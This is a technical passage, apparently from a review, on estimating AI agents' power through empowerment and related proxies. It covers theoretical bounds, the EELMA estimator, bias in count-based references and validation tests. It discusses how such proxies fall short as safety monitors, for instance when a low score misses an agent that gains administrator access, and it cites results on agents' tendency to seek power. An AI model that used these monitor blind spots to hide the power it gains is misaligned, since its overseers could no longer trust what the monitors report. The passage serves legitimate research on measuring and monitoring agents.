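This also explains the size of the gap. The proof treats every outcome as if the action had made it 2.8 times as likely. That is right when the button works, but a failed press leads to an outcome that the action made only 0.4 times as likely, a factor of seven lower. Failures happen 30% of the time, so the proof overstates the information by $0.3 \times \log_2 7 = 0.842$ bits, which is exactly the difference between the page's goal-attainment power of 1.485 bits and its empowerment of 0.643 bits.

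Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out $\zeta = 1$. For larger exponents, they prove a weaker inequality that first subtracts $(\zeta - 1)$ times the uncertainty about the outcome given the action from the mutual information. Without that subtraction, the inequality can fail. For example, the page with two buttons that each toss a coin between a different pair of outcomes has an empowerment of 1 bit, but its goal-attainment power at $\zeta = 2$ is zero.

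Mistakes and ignorance break the inequality even at $\zeta = 1$, because they lower goal-attainment power and leave empowerment unchanged. The login form has 100 candidate passwords, one of which is correct, and empowerment there is 1 bit. An agent that doesn't know the password reaches the control panel 1% of the time and the error page 99% of the time, so its goal-attainment power is $\log_2(0.01 + 0.99) = 0$. Once it finds the password, its goal-attainment power rises to 1 bit.

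The inequality can also hold on one page and fail on another for the same agent. If an agent presses the button it wants 71% of the time, its goal-attainment power on a page with four reliable exits is 1.51 bits, below the empowerment of 2 bits. On a page with unreliable exits, its goal-attainment power is 1.07 bits, above the empowerment of 0.643 bits.

The restriction to a single choice excludes most agent tasks. In Song and colleagues' main web experiments, successful runs by the OpenAI models averaged between 14 and 22 steps. Heitzig and Potham offer only a conjecture for sequences of choices.

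### Information about skills and adapted reward

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, avoid both ergodicity and Boltzmann rationality. They consider an agent with a repertoire of skills, where a skill is a complete way of acting, including reactions to what happens. The agent learns the reward function and then follows whichever skill has the highest expected reward. Averaging that reward over many reward functions gives the adapted reward $J_{\text{adapt}}$, a close relative of average optimal value. If $Z$ now stands for the choice of skill and $S^+$ for a later state,

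$$J_{\text{adapt}} \ge \frac{I(Z;S^+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

Each bit of information therefore guarantees an average reward of about 0.34. In the standard case, the rewards of different states are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. With this variance, splitting every state into two equally likely versions doesn't change the result.

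The proof starts with an agent that uses one particular skill if it beats the average skill for the given reward function. The best skill must do at least as well as this strategy. The difference between the particular skill's reward and the average skill's reward is normally distributed around zero, so its typical size depends on how far the skill's future states depart from the average. The proof then shows that skills cannot carry much information about the future unless these departures are large.

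An earlier paper, *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), proved that maximizing mutual information gives the best starting point for adapting to an unknown reward, under a particular adaptation procedure. It also showed that the resulting skills do not in general include every optimal policy, however many skills the agent learns.

Ji and colleagues' theorem holds for any set of skills, so a skill can be just one click followed by the agent's usual behaviour. The information in the theorem is then the agent's effective empowerment at that state. But the adapted reward is what the agent would get if it always made the best first click for its goal, and a language model may not be able to identify that click.

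The theorem also assumes that every difference between states is equally likely to matter. Ji and colleagues show that the guarantee shrinks when some differences matter less, and disappears if one of them never matters. If nobody cares whether the shop ends up in A or B, the page with two exits still provides 1 bit of information, but choosing between them is worth nothing.

Finally, the theorem requires a finite set of states. Ji and colleagues construct cases in continuous environments where information grows without limit while the skills' rewards become almost identical. Something similar can happen with text, although text is not continuous. An agent that can write any of 1,024 serial numbers in a comment field has 10 bits of influence over the page but may achieve nothing with it.

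### Why a bound does not preserve order

Even with every premise in place, an inequality constrains each state separately and doesn't compare one state with another. Goal-attainment power at $\zeta = 1$ is at least as large as empowerment on both of these pages, as Heitzig and Potham's proposition requires, yet the two measures rank the pages in opposite orders:

| Page | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 1 (bits) |
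|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 1 | 1 |
| Unreliable exits | 0.643 | 1.485 |

Ji and colleagues say that their theorem does not give a ranking, and illustrate this with two states. One gives perfect control over two outcomes, which is 1 bit of information. The other has three outcomes, and each skill reaches its target 77% of the time, which is 0.57 bits. The state with three outcomes has the higher average adapted reward, 0.95 against 0.80. However, the variance of the rewards depends on the number of outcomes, so the rewards are larger where there are three, which weakens the example. If both states share the same rewards, the average is 0.95 for the state with three outcomes and 0.98 for the state with two, so the reversal disappears.

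The five pages give a sounder example. With the same rewards for all four outcomes, the average adapted reward is lower for two exits (1.13) than for unreliable exits (1.24), even though two exits carries more information.

A stronger result, that power is always the same increasing function of the proxy, would guarantee the right order. This holds on pages whose buttons always work, where empowerment and average optimal value both rise with the number of exits. It no longer holds once some buttons are less reliable than others.

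A bound on the gap between power and its proxy can also show that one state has more power than another. Suppose power is never less than the proxy and never exceeds it by more than $\delta$. If one state's proxy score is more than $\delta$ above another's, it must have more power. On pages with four equally unreliable buttons, goal-attainment power at $\zeta = 1$ exceeds empowerment by at most 0.87 bits. Four reliable exits have 1.36 bits more empowerment than the unreliable buttons, so they must also have more power. Two reliable exits have only 0.36 bits more, so the bound doesn't show whether they have more power.

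None of the three theorems has such a limit. The bound in Ji and colleagues' theorem loosens as the environment grows. If every exit works, the average adapted reward is 2.3 times the guaranteed minimum with two outcomes and 5.1 times with sixteen, and a website has far more than sixteen states.

The inequalities are also of limited use for safety monitoring because, at best, they show that a high score rules out low power. Concluding that an agent is harmless requires a guarantee that a low score rules out high power. For example, an agent that always types the correct administrator's password has zero effective empowerment at the login form, even though it gains administrator access.

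Estimation weakens the guarantee further. Song and colleagues train their networks jointly to score how well a later observation fits the current one, both with and without the agent's action. The training maximizes a lower bound on information in each case, and they estimate effective empowerment as the average score with the action minus the average score without it. That difference is not a bound on effective empowerment, so a theorem about effective empowerment doesn't automatically apply to their estimate.

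### Bounds as training objectives

Defenders of these proxies can reply that a loose bound may be good enough for training. A developer who trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment doesn't need the proxy to rank every pair of states correctly. The trained assistant only has to help the person, and the developer can test that directly.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trained assistants for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked using only an estimate of effective empowerment as the reward. In a cramped kitchen, teams with this assistant scored 91 points, compared with 69 with an assistant that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the player's reward. The empowerment-trained assistant also had the highest score in the two other kitchens. The players were simulated, and real people may act differently.

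Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to seek states with a high estimated lower bound on empowerment. In the survival game Crafter, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. The researchers had to choose what the agents should control, and they counted only the agent's inventory because otherwise the agent could have gained empowerment from skills that lower its own health.

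An upper bound can also be useful. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a writing assistant to suggest text that a person would gain little empowerment from writing themselves. It estimates an upper bound on that empowerment from how unpredictable the person's next words are. If the bound is low, the person gives up little influence by letting the assistant write those words. The method uses a discount factor of zero, which counts only the immediate next state, so a theorem that requires a discount factor close to 1 does not support it.

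If training an agent on a proxy for power works well, that supports using the proxy as an objective in the environments tested. It doesn't show that the proxy measures power correctly, and training can make things worse where the proxy and power diverge. For example, an agent that maximizes empowerment would leave the page with unreliable exits for the page with two exits. By Ji and colleagues' theorem, this raises its guaranteed reward from 0.22 to 0.34, but its average adapted reward falls from 1.24 to 1.13.

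## Checking a proxy against exact values

None of the known bounds guarantees that a proxy ranks states correctly by power, so researchers test proxies by experiment, often in environments small enough to compute exact values.

### Setting up the test

Before using an estimator on the shop website, a researcher could let an agent use the five control pages, feed the records to the estimator, and compare its score for each page with the exact value.

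The reference value has to measure the same quantity that the proxy is meant to estimate. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues warn that recent work does not always distinguish empowerment from effective empowerment. For the agent that presses its favourite of four exits 97% of the time, an estimator of effective empowerment should return 0.24 bits. A researcher who compared that estimate with the page's empowerment of 2 bits would wrongly record a large error.

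The test should also give the estimator the kind of data it would have in a large environment. If the estimator will take text from the website as input, the test should use similarly inconsistent text and about as few visits to each state. A test with tidy state numbers and thousands of visits would only show how the estimator performs on unusually good data.

### Four measures of error

If $e_i$ is the exact value of state $i$ and $\hat e_i$ is the proxy's score, the bias and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) over $n$ states are

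$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat e_i - e_i), \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat e_i - e_i)^2}$$

Bias shows whether the scores are too high or too low on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. They don't cancel in the RMSE, which gives large errors more weight. The squared RMSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, so the RMSE is never smaller than the absolute bias.

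Rank agreement shows whether the proxy puts the states in the right order. The loss from choosing by the proxy is the exact value of the most powerful state minus the exact value of the state the proxy scores highest.

The table shows how three imaginary proxies for empowerment score on all four measures. The test uses four of the pages, whose exact values are 0 bits (one exit), 0.643 bits (unreliable exits), 1 bit (two exits) and 2 bits (four exits).

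| Proxy | Bias (bits) | RMSE (bits) | ρ | Cost of choosing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.3 to every page | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores one exit at 0.7, the rest correctly | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Scores four exits at 0.9, the rest correctly | −0.28 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 1 |

The proxy that adds 0.3 everywhere would trigger a fixed-threshold alarm too early, but it never leads to the wrong page, and subtracting 0.3 corrects it. The other two proxies have the same rank agreement because each swaps two neighbours in the ranking, but only the one that underrates four exits would lead someone to the wrong page.

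Rank agreement also depends on which states the researcher includes. Adding six weak pages that every proxy ranks correctly would raise the last proxy's $\rho$ from 0.8 to 0.99, although that proxy would still choose the wrong page. A good test therefore includes states with similar power, such as pages with two exits and pages with unreliable exits.

### Earlier tests

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) estimated empowerment from images. They trained a decoder network to predict an agent's actions from the states before and after them. The uncertainty about the actions (their entropy), minus the decoder's average log loss in predicting them, is a lower bound on the mutual information.

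The gap between the bound and the true value depends on the decoder. On the page with unreliable exits, if an agent presses the four buttons equally often, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which one it pressed. A perfect decoder assigns a probability of 70% to the button that matches the outcome, and the bound equals the true value of 0.643 bits. An overconfident decoder that assigns 97% gives a bound of about −0.02 bits, which is valid but useless.

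Mohamed and Rezende tested their estimator in rooms with at most 400 states. They calculated exact empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, while the estimator received only images of 20 by 20 pixels. Their maps of the exact and estimated values for three environments have peaks in the same places. For one of the three, a pair of connected rooms, they report a correlation of 1.00 and an $R^2$ of 0.90.

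A correlation of 1.00 means that the estimates lie on a straight line when plotted against the exact values. Since $R^2$ is lower, it presumably measures how closely the estimates match the exact values themselves. If so, the estimates are shifted or stretched, and their RMSE is about 32% of the standard deviation of the exact values.

Mohamed and Rezende argue that the location of the highest empowerment is what matters for choosing actions. Knowing that location is enough for an agent that can jump to any state, but an agent that looks one step ahead, as theirs does, also needs to rank neighbouring squares correctly all along its route. The correlation suggests that such an agent would have the correct ranking in the two rooms.

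This success did not carry over to harder environments. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues used the 2015 method as a baseline for controlling a simulated ant in an arena. Empowerment should be higher away from the walls, but training was unstable and the ant hardly moved.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) needed a proxy fast enough to train an assistant while a person played a computer game. From each state, they simulated random actions and took the variance of the final positions. They put a map of this proxy for a swinging pendulum beside a map of the pendulum's known empowerment. Both maps peak where the pendulum stands upright and are low where it has too little energy to swing over the top. They compared the maps only by eye and reported no correlation or error measure.

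They also used a grid in which an assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. Here they compared how well the assistant helped, rather than the values of states. They rewarded the assistant with either the person's empowerment, estimated from 1,000 sampled runs, or the proxy. When blocks trapped the person in a corner, the person needed an average of 5.24 steps to reach the goal with the empowerment reward and 8.79 with the proxy, which is 68% more. In the centre of the grid, the averages were 4.8 and 6.71, a 40% increase. The person nearly always reached the goal.

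Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy does not measure true empowerment accurately and that it assumes equal noise in every state. Variance also depends on how far apart the reachable positions are. An agent that can reach positions 0 and 10 has a variance of 25, while one that can reach positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a variance of only 1.25, despite having twice as many options.

### How EELMA works

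Song and colleagues' estimator, EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), works from records of what an agent read and did, and needs no list of states. A pretrained language model, the encoder, first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings should get similar numbers, so "(1,2)" and "x=1, y=2" can count as the same place.

EELMA then takes an observation $o$ from a run, the action $a$ that followed, and an observation $o_*$ from a random number of steps later. It trains two scores:

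- The score without the action measures how well $o_*$ fits $o$. Training raises this score for the true later observation and lowers it for later observations from other runs.
- The score with the action works the same way, but the network also sees $a$.

This is called contrastive training, because the networks learn by contrasting the true future with false ones. If it succeeds, the scores approach

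$$\log\frac{P(o_* \mid o)}{P(o_*)} + C_2(o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{P(o_* \mid o, a)}{P(o_*)} + C_1(o,a)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are leftover errors. Subtracting the score without the action from the score with it removes $P(o_*)$, which is how common the later observation is overall. What remains shows how much more likely the action made that future. The average of this difference is EELMA's estimate of effective empowerment.

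For example, suppose an agent presses the four reliable exits equally often, and outcome A makes up 5% of all later observations in the data. When the agent presses button A, the score without the action should be $\log_2(0.25/0.05) = 2.32$ bits and the score with the action $\log_2(1/0.05) = 4.32$ bits. The difference is the correct 2 bits, and it would be the same if outcome A made up 1% of the data.

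With unreliable exits, a press that works has a difference of $\log_2(0.7/0.25) = 1.49$ bits, and a press that fails has one of $\log_2(0.1/0.25) = -1.32$ bits. Presses work 70% of the time and fail 30% of the time, so the average is 0.643 bits. Single steps can therefore have negative scores even if the estimator is perfect. But a negative average for a state must be an error, because mutual information is never negative.

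Subtraction does not remove the leftover errors $C_1$ and $C_2$. They vanish only with perfect training and an unlimited supply of false futures, but EELMA contrasts each true future with the false futures in a batch of 256. The errors depend on the current observation and action, so they can raise one state's score and lower another's. This can change the ranking of states as well as their average score.

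### The Gridworld and Hanoi tests

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two games they had turned into text. In Gridworld, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini starts in the corner of a grid of 25 squares and has to reach a random goal. In one version, fixed boxes confine the agent to two squares. In another, fixed boxes leave it a way out. In the third, boxes surround the agent, but it can move them.

In the Tower of Hanoi, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves four disks between three rods, one at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The disks have 81 possible configurations, and each run has a random start and goal.

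Some of the expected results follow from the rules. The shut-in agent can only be in two places, so its empowerment cannot exceed 1 bit. In Hanoi, an agent has two legal moves when all the disks are on one rod and three otherwise, so stacked disks should give less control. EELMA's estimates fit both expectations. They were very low for the shut-in agent, higher when there was a way out and highest with movable boxes. In Hanoi, they were higher when the disks were spread out. Actions that changed the state also scored higher than illegal moves that left it unchanged.

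Song and colleagues compared EELMA state by state with a reference they call direct estimation. Spearman's correlation between the two was between 0.80 and 0.94 across the games. Hanoi has 14 configurations if we count those that differ only in the names of the rods as one. Among 14 items, a correlation of 0.94 means that items are typically off by about 1.4 places, and 0.80 means about 2.5 places. That is accurate enough to separate weak states from strong ones, but not to guarantee the right choice between two strong ones.

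To test the effect of wording, they had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite each observation in varied language. Direct estimation treats every new sentence as a new state, so they expected it to fail. The table gives each method's RMSE against direct estimation on the original text.

| Method | Gridworld RMSE (bits) | Tower of Hanoi RMSE (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |
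| EELMA, paraphrased | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Direct estimation, paraphrased | 0.302 | 0.438 |

The mean reference value is 0.134 bits in Gridworld and 0.295 bits in Hanoi, so EELMA's errors with fixed wording are 42% and 54% of the mean. Direct estimation on paraphrased text (last row) gave mean estimates of only 0.011 and 0.082 bits, so its error is roughly what one would get by scoring every state near zero. EELMA's error with fixed wording is about a fifth of the direct estimation error in Gridworld and just over a third in Hanoi.

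Song and colleagues also used the games to study what affects effective empowerment. Removing the instruction to reason in writing before acting lowered the agents' scores from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Hanoi. Giving the agent a memory of three earlier steps raised its score in Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Average reward moved in the same direction as the scores.

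They also compared effective empowerment with the maximum any way of acting could achieve. As they raised the number of boxes from four to seven, or disks from three to five, the agents achieved a smaller share of the maximum and earned less reward. These results support effective empowerment as a measure of skill, but they don't test EELMA's accuracy, because nobody can work out from the rules how much a missing memory should lower the score.

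### Errors in the reference

Song and colleagues estimate what they call the ground truth from recorded runs instead of calculating it from the rules of the games. In this method, direct estimation, they count how often each later state followed each state and action, turn the counts into probabilities and compute the mutual information.

Estimates based on counts tend to show influence where there is none. If someone presses each of the four buttons on the random-exits page once, every button has a single recorded outcome and appears to lead there every time. If all four outcomes differ, the calculation gives 2 bits. On average it gives 1.32 bits, although the true value is zero.

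More data reduces the error. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives its approximate size. For $A$ possible actions, $S$ possible later states and $N$ visits, counted mutual information is too high by about

$$\frac{(A-1)(S-1)}{2N} \text{ nats}$$

The formula follows from a simpler one for entropy. Estimating entropy from counts over $k$ categories gives a value about $(k-1)/(2N)$ nats too low, because a sample misses some of the variety. Mutual information is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the later states, minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy is underestimated the most because it covers $AS$ categories, so subtracting it makes the mutual information estimate too high.

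With 4 actions, 20 later states and 100 visits, the bias is $3 \times 19/200 = 0.285$ nats, or about 0.41 bits. That is more than the mean reference value in either game.

The bias can also change the ranking. If the agent has no influence in either of two states, but visited one 100 times and the other 1,000 times, the estimates from the counts are 0.41 and 0.04 bits, so the less visited state looks about ten times as powerful. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012), which uses mutual information to rank pairs of variables, discusses a correction of the same form.

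In Hanoi, this bias might explain why EELMA's mean of 0.223 bits is 0.072 below the reference. Suppose the agent tries three different moves in each configuration and 20 configurations can follow. The bias would then be 0.072 bits if each configuration were visited about 380 times. Song and colleagues recorded 800 runs. Even if all of them were Hanoi runs, they would have to average about 39 moves to reach that many visits, although no two configurations are more than 15 moves apart. If they averaged 15 moves, the bias would be about 0.19 bits. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that EELMA's estimate could be closer to the true value than the reference is.

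The formula assumes that every action can lead to every later state. If each of four buttons always opens its own page, and "later" means the next step, counting slightly underestimates the information instead. Song and colleagues define the later state as the state a random number of steps ahead, but when they describe the counting they call it the successor state, which could mean the next one. The formula also assumes that visits are independent, but steps from the same run resemble one another, so 100 visits may contain less information than 100 independent ones would.

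Very rare states have the opposite problem. After a single visit, the counts contain one action and one outcome, so the estimate is always zero. Paraphrasing causes this problem for direct estimation because almost every sentence is new. The problem could also occur without paraphrasing in the Gridworld version with movable boxes, where one agent and four boxes can be arranged on the 25 squares in more than 265,000 ways.

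Subtracting the expected bias helps only if there is plenty of data. In the example of one press per button, the formula would subtract 1.62 bits from an average of 1.32, leaving a negative result. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same failure in real data. The average correction was 0.114 bits with many samples for each cell of the table of counts, but 3.739 bits with few samples, which made the estimated information negative. More sophisticated corrections also failed, but their estimates were not impossible values, so a user could more easily miss the error.

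*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) notes that counting tends to overestimate mutual information, while estimators that train a network on a lower bound may underestimate it if the network learns poorly. EELMA could do either, because the difference of two scores it computes is not itself a lower bound. A gap between EELMA's estimate and one from counting therefore doesn't show which is wrong.

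Counting and EELMA also share an error, so comparing them doesn't expose it. In Gridworld, the goal appears in the agent's instructions but not in its observations. Suppose the goal is on the right and the agent steps right. It will probably be on the right later, partly because of that step and partly because it will keep heading for the goal. Both methods attribute both effects to the step. In an extreme case, an agent might always tap one button before going left and another before going right. Even if the buttons did nothing, both methods would attribute a full bit of influence to them.

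A researcher could build a better reference for Hanoi, since the rules are known and only the language model's choices are uncertain. They could show the model each of the 81 configurations with each of the other 80 as the goal, record 20 answers for each pair (about 130,000 in total) and calculate the futures from the rules. If the agent remembers earlier steps, the state would have to include that memory. To separate the effect of an action from that of the goal, the researcher could choose the agent's next action at random and let the agent continue from there.

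The researcher can also check for bias without collecting new records, by shuffling the actions among visits to the same state and counting again. Shuffling destroys any real connection between actions and futures, so any information still measured between them is roughly the bias.

### A conflict in the Hanoi results

The results for paraphrased Hanoi are inconsistent. A chart in Song and colleagues' appendix shows a mean of 0.025 bits for EELMA on the paraphrased text and a reference mean of 0.295 bits, a gap of 0.270 bits. Their table of errors gives an RMSE of 0.127, but the RMSE cannot be smaller than the gap between the means if both are calculated over the same states with the same weights.

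The mean and the RMSE could conflict because the mean weights each configuration by how often the agent visited it, while the RMSE weights all configurations equally. For both numbers to be right with this weighting, the visits would have to be as concentrated as if the agent spent all its time in at most 18 of the 81 configurations, which is unlikely with random starts and goals. The numbers might also come from different training runs, or one of them might be wrong.

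The answer affects whether we should conclude that EELMA copes with varied wording. By RMSE, paraphrasing did not make EELMA less accurate in Hanoi. But its mean estimate was more than 90% too low, and worse than direct estimation's mean of 0.082 bits on the same paraphrased text. Song and colleagues describe EELMA as robust to varied wording in the main text, but report in the appendix that its performance in Hanoi degraded substantially. Until someone resolves the conflict, only the Gridworld results support the claim of robustness.

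A poor result in Hanoi might come from the paraphrases rather than from EELMA. The prompt for the Hanoi paraphrases includes an instruction to vary the vocabulary, and the one for Gridworld includes an instruction to be as creative as possible. One rewritten Hanoi state describes the four disks on a rod as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". If a paraphrase loses the position of a disk, no estimator can recover it from that text. Comparing each paraphrase with the original state would show how often this happened.

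### Choosing the encoder

Song and colleagues also used the paraphrased Gridworld to test how much EELMA's accuracy depends on the encoder. They adapted three encoders with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The smallest encoder, MiniLM (22 million parameters), was the most accurate, with an RMSE of 0.034 bits. The RMSE was 0.045 bits for E5-Base (110 million) and 0.054 bits for E5-Small (33 million).

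In a separate test with E5-Small, the RMSE was 0.107 bits without adaptation and 0.056 with LoRA. Training collapsed when it updated the last two layers or the whole encoder.

E5-Small with LoRA on paraphrased Gridworld text appears to have three different errors across these tests: 0.048, 0.054 and 0.056 bits. If the set-ups were the same, the error can vary by up to 0.008 bits between training runs. The apparent improvement from paraphrasing in Gridworld, from 0.056 to 0.048, is no larger than that, and the gap between E5-Small and E5-Base is not much larger, at 0.009 bits. The benefit of LoRA over no adaptation is much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

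For websites, Song and colleagues use a much larger encoder, with 7 billion parameters, and add a layer to the networks that compute the scores. The tests on small games therefore support the general method but don't cover the version used on websites. A researcher could test that version by running it on Gridworld and Hanoi too.

### Asking a language model for the value

A simpler proxy is to ask a language model how much empowerment each state gives. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and statistics about each state, such as how many times it was visited and how many different states came next. The model's scores were 10 to 25 times too high. They conclude that a language model can explain empowerment without being able to calculate it.

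The test doesn't support that conclusion well, because the prompt didn't describe the quantity that the model's answers were compared with. The prompt defined empowerment as the maximum over all ways of acting, while the reference was effective empowerment. The model also had to give a score from 0 to 10 instead of a number of bits. The lowest example of a good score in the prompt is 3.25, which is 24 times the mean reference value in Gridworld and 11 times that in Hanoi. A model that stayed close to the examples would have produced the reported error.

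A fair test would either require the language model to give its scores in bits, under the same definition as the reference, or compare only the order of the states, since a model whose scores are 20 times too high could still rank every state correctly.

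## Validation where no exact value can be computed

Nobody can compute the exact power of a page on a real shop website, so a researcher who wants to use a proxy there needs other evidence that it works. Good results on a grid aren't enough, because a website differs from a grid in ways that affect the estimator.

### Why success in a small environment may not carry over

Web pages are longer and more varied than descriptions of a game. In Song and colleagues' web experiments, the agent reads each page as an outline of its text, links and buttons, up to a limit of 4,096 tokens (a token is roughly a short word). A link past that limit may never appear in the records EELMA learns from.

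A website also has many more possible futures, which can leave contrastive training with little to learn from. Suppose the current page narrows the future to four of 4,096 equally common pages, and the agent's click decides which of the four comes next. The click then carries 2 bits of information about the future. EELMA learns by distinguishing the true future from 255 false ones, but in 78% of batches none of the false ones is among those four pages. The network can then identify the true future without knowing the click, so it learns little about what clicks do. If the site had only 16 pages, this would almost never happen. Song and Ermon (2019) describe a related limit in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*. A standard contrastive estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256.

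Longer horizons cause another problem, because few sampled futures reach them. No square on an empty grid of 25 squares is more than eight steps away, but an administrator's account on a website may become useful only after 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, only 12% of the sampled futures lie at least that far ahead.

An estimator also has no data on states that the agent never visits. GPT-4o-mini never logged in during its 182 runs of the login experiment, so an estimator trained only on those runs would have no data on the control panel. Pooling records from different agents can also make an estimate wrong. Suppose one agent always takes the first of two exits and another always takes the second. Each has an effective empowerment of zero, but an estimator trained on their pooled records would give 1 bit.

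The version of an estimator that works best can differ between environments. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues tried a version that takes the agent's starting state into account. It produced sensible behaviour when only the position of a ball or of three cubes counted, and it was the best version in Crafter. But when all 42 variables describing a simulated ant and its ball counted, it gave high information estimates for tiny, meaningless movements.

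### Pairs of states with a known order

We can sometimes prove that one state has more power than another without knowing how much power either has. A proxy fails this check if it ranks the two states in the wrong order.

Turner and colleagues show how to build these pairs for average optimal value. For each starting state and policy, they record how much discounted time the agent spends in every state. One state contains a copy of another's options if swapping the names of some pairs of states makes its records include every record of the other state that is strictly the best for some reward function. The state with the copy then has at least as much power for "most" reward distributions, at every discount factor.

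By "most", the theorem means that if the same rewards are rearranged among the states in every possible way, the page with more options is guaranteed to give more power at least as often as it gives less. Suppose one page leads only to A, and another lets the agent choose between B and C. If only A has a reward, the first page gives more power. If that reward is moved to B or C, the second page gives more power, so it does so in two of the three cases. If the rewards of all states are independent and follow the same distribution, rearranging them doesn't change their joint distribution, so the page with more options gives at least as much power.

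The theorem orders the pages with one, two and four exits. It doesn't order the page with two exits relative to the page with unreliable exits, because neither set of options contains a copy of the other. A copy has to match the probabilities exactly, so the theorem wouldn't apply even if the four buttons worked 99.9% of the time. With uniform rewards, that page would have a power of 0.80, compared with 0.667 for the page with two exits. The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite and that the agent observes it fully and plays optimally.

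The easiest way to meet the copy condition on a website is to make two copies of the whole site and disable one link in one of them. Every plan that works on the restricted site then works identically on the full one, however large or unpredictable the site is. But the disabled link must not open its own error page, because that page would be an option that the full site lacks.

A proxy that only counts links would pass this test, so the researcher should add pairs in which the page with fewer links has more power. For example, a page with two links to different places contains a copy of the options on a page with four links to the same place, so in theory it has more power.

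A second theorem covers agents that care only about long-run average reward. It compares only where agents can end up, so it ranks four exits at the end of a corridor above two exits available now. The same ranking holds for discount factors close enough to 1. In the earlier example with five forced steps, 0.9 was close enough, but 0.8 was not.

These results concern the power of states, but agents need not choose the more powerful state. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.667. The second action is still the best choice for two thirds of reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour.

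*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a condition for predicting an agent's choices without assuming that it plays optimally. Suppose Pac-Man can either die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. If exchanging the values of outcomes can turn each setting that leads to death into two different settings that lead to survival, then at least twice as many settings favour survival as favour death. The result doesn't cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever its settings. A researcher could use the result to test a measure of power-seeking tendency, after checking that changing the agent's goal redirects its choices.

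An added option cannot lower empowerment either, since the best way of acting can leave it unused, but it can lower effective empowerment. An agent that uses two exits equally often has 1 bit of effective empowerment. If a third exit appears and the agent always takes it, the score falls to zero. EELMA's scores could therefore contradict Turner and colleagues' order and still be correct. To get a known order for effective empowerment, the researcher also has to fix the agent's behaviour, for example by making it choose every available option equally often.

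Song and Ermon propose three further checks that suit any estimator of mutual information:

- If two variables are independent, the estimate should be zero.
- Discarding part of the data should never raise the estimate.
- Two independent copies of the same data should give twice the estimate for one.

For a shop, the third check could use two separate copies of the site in two windows, with an agent acting independently in each. When Song and Ermon ran the checks on images, none of the existing estimators they considered passed all three. Methods that directly compare true pairs with false ones, as contrastive training does, did poorly when there was a lot of information and failed the doubling check. *MIST* (2025) applies the same three checks to a newer estimator. Failing a check shows that something is wrong with an estimate even when nobody knows the true value, though an estimate that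 passes all three may still be inaccurate.

### Granting and removing access

A researcher can also change what an agent can access and see whether the proxy changes too. Song and colleagues did something close to this with a website for administering a shop. They switched off the automatic login that agents normally get, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before it could do its task.

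GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs, and those 137 runs took about 12 steps on average. Song and colleagues describe the page with the password as hidden, but the general prompt in their appendix includes the page's address. If the agents received that line, they had little searching to do.

EELMA's average estimate was 0.268 bits for valid typing and −0.094 bits for invalid typing. These figures average the entries within each run first, whereas the table gives every typed entry equal weight.

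| Typed text | Valid | Invalid | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 (458 entries) | 0.170 (22 entries) | 0.278 |
| Password | 0.210 (244 entries) | −0.152 (265 entries) | 0.362 |
| Both together | 0.365 (702 entries) | −0.127 (287 entries) | 0.492 |

For passwords, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. For usernames, the probability is 32%, so the experiment doesn't establish a difference, but 22 invalid usernames are too few to rule one out.

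The combined gap is larger than the gap for passwords or usernames alone because usernames score higher than passwords and make up 65% of the valid entries but only 8% of the invalid ones. The run averages have the same problem, with a gap of 0.362 bits overall but 0.266 for passwords and 0.204 for usernames. The password figures are therefore better evidence than the combined comparison.

Song and colleagues suggest the username matters less because a valid username is useless without the right password. That would explain a small gap, but not why valid usernames have the highest scores in the table. Perhaps an agent that types a valid username has usually found the password too, so the username predicts a successful login without causing it.

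#### Why a negative score must be an error

Mutual information is an average over actions, and even the contribution of a single action $a$ cannot be negative:

$$D_a = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,\log_2\frac{P(s \mid a)}{P(s)} \ge 0$$

To see why, use the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$. Applied to $x = P(s)/P(s \mid a)$, it gives

$$-D_a \le \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_s \big(P(s) - P(s \mid a)\big) \le 0$$

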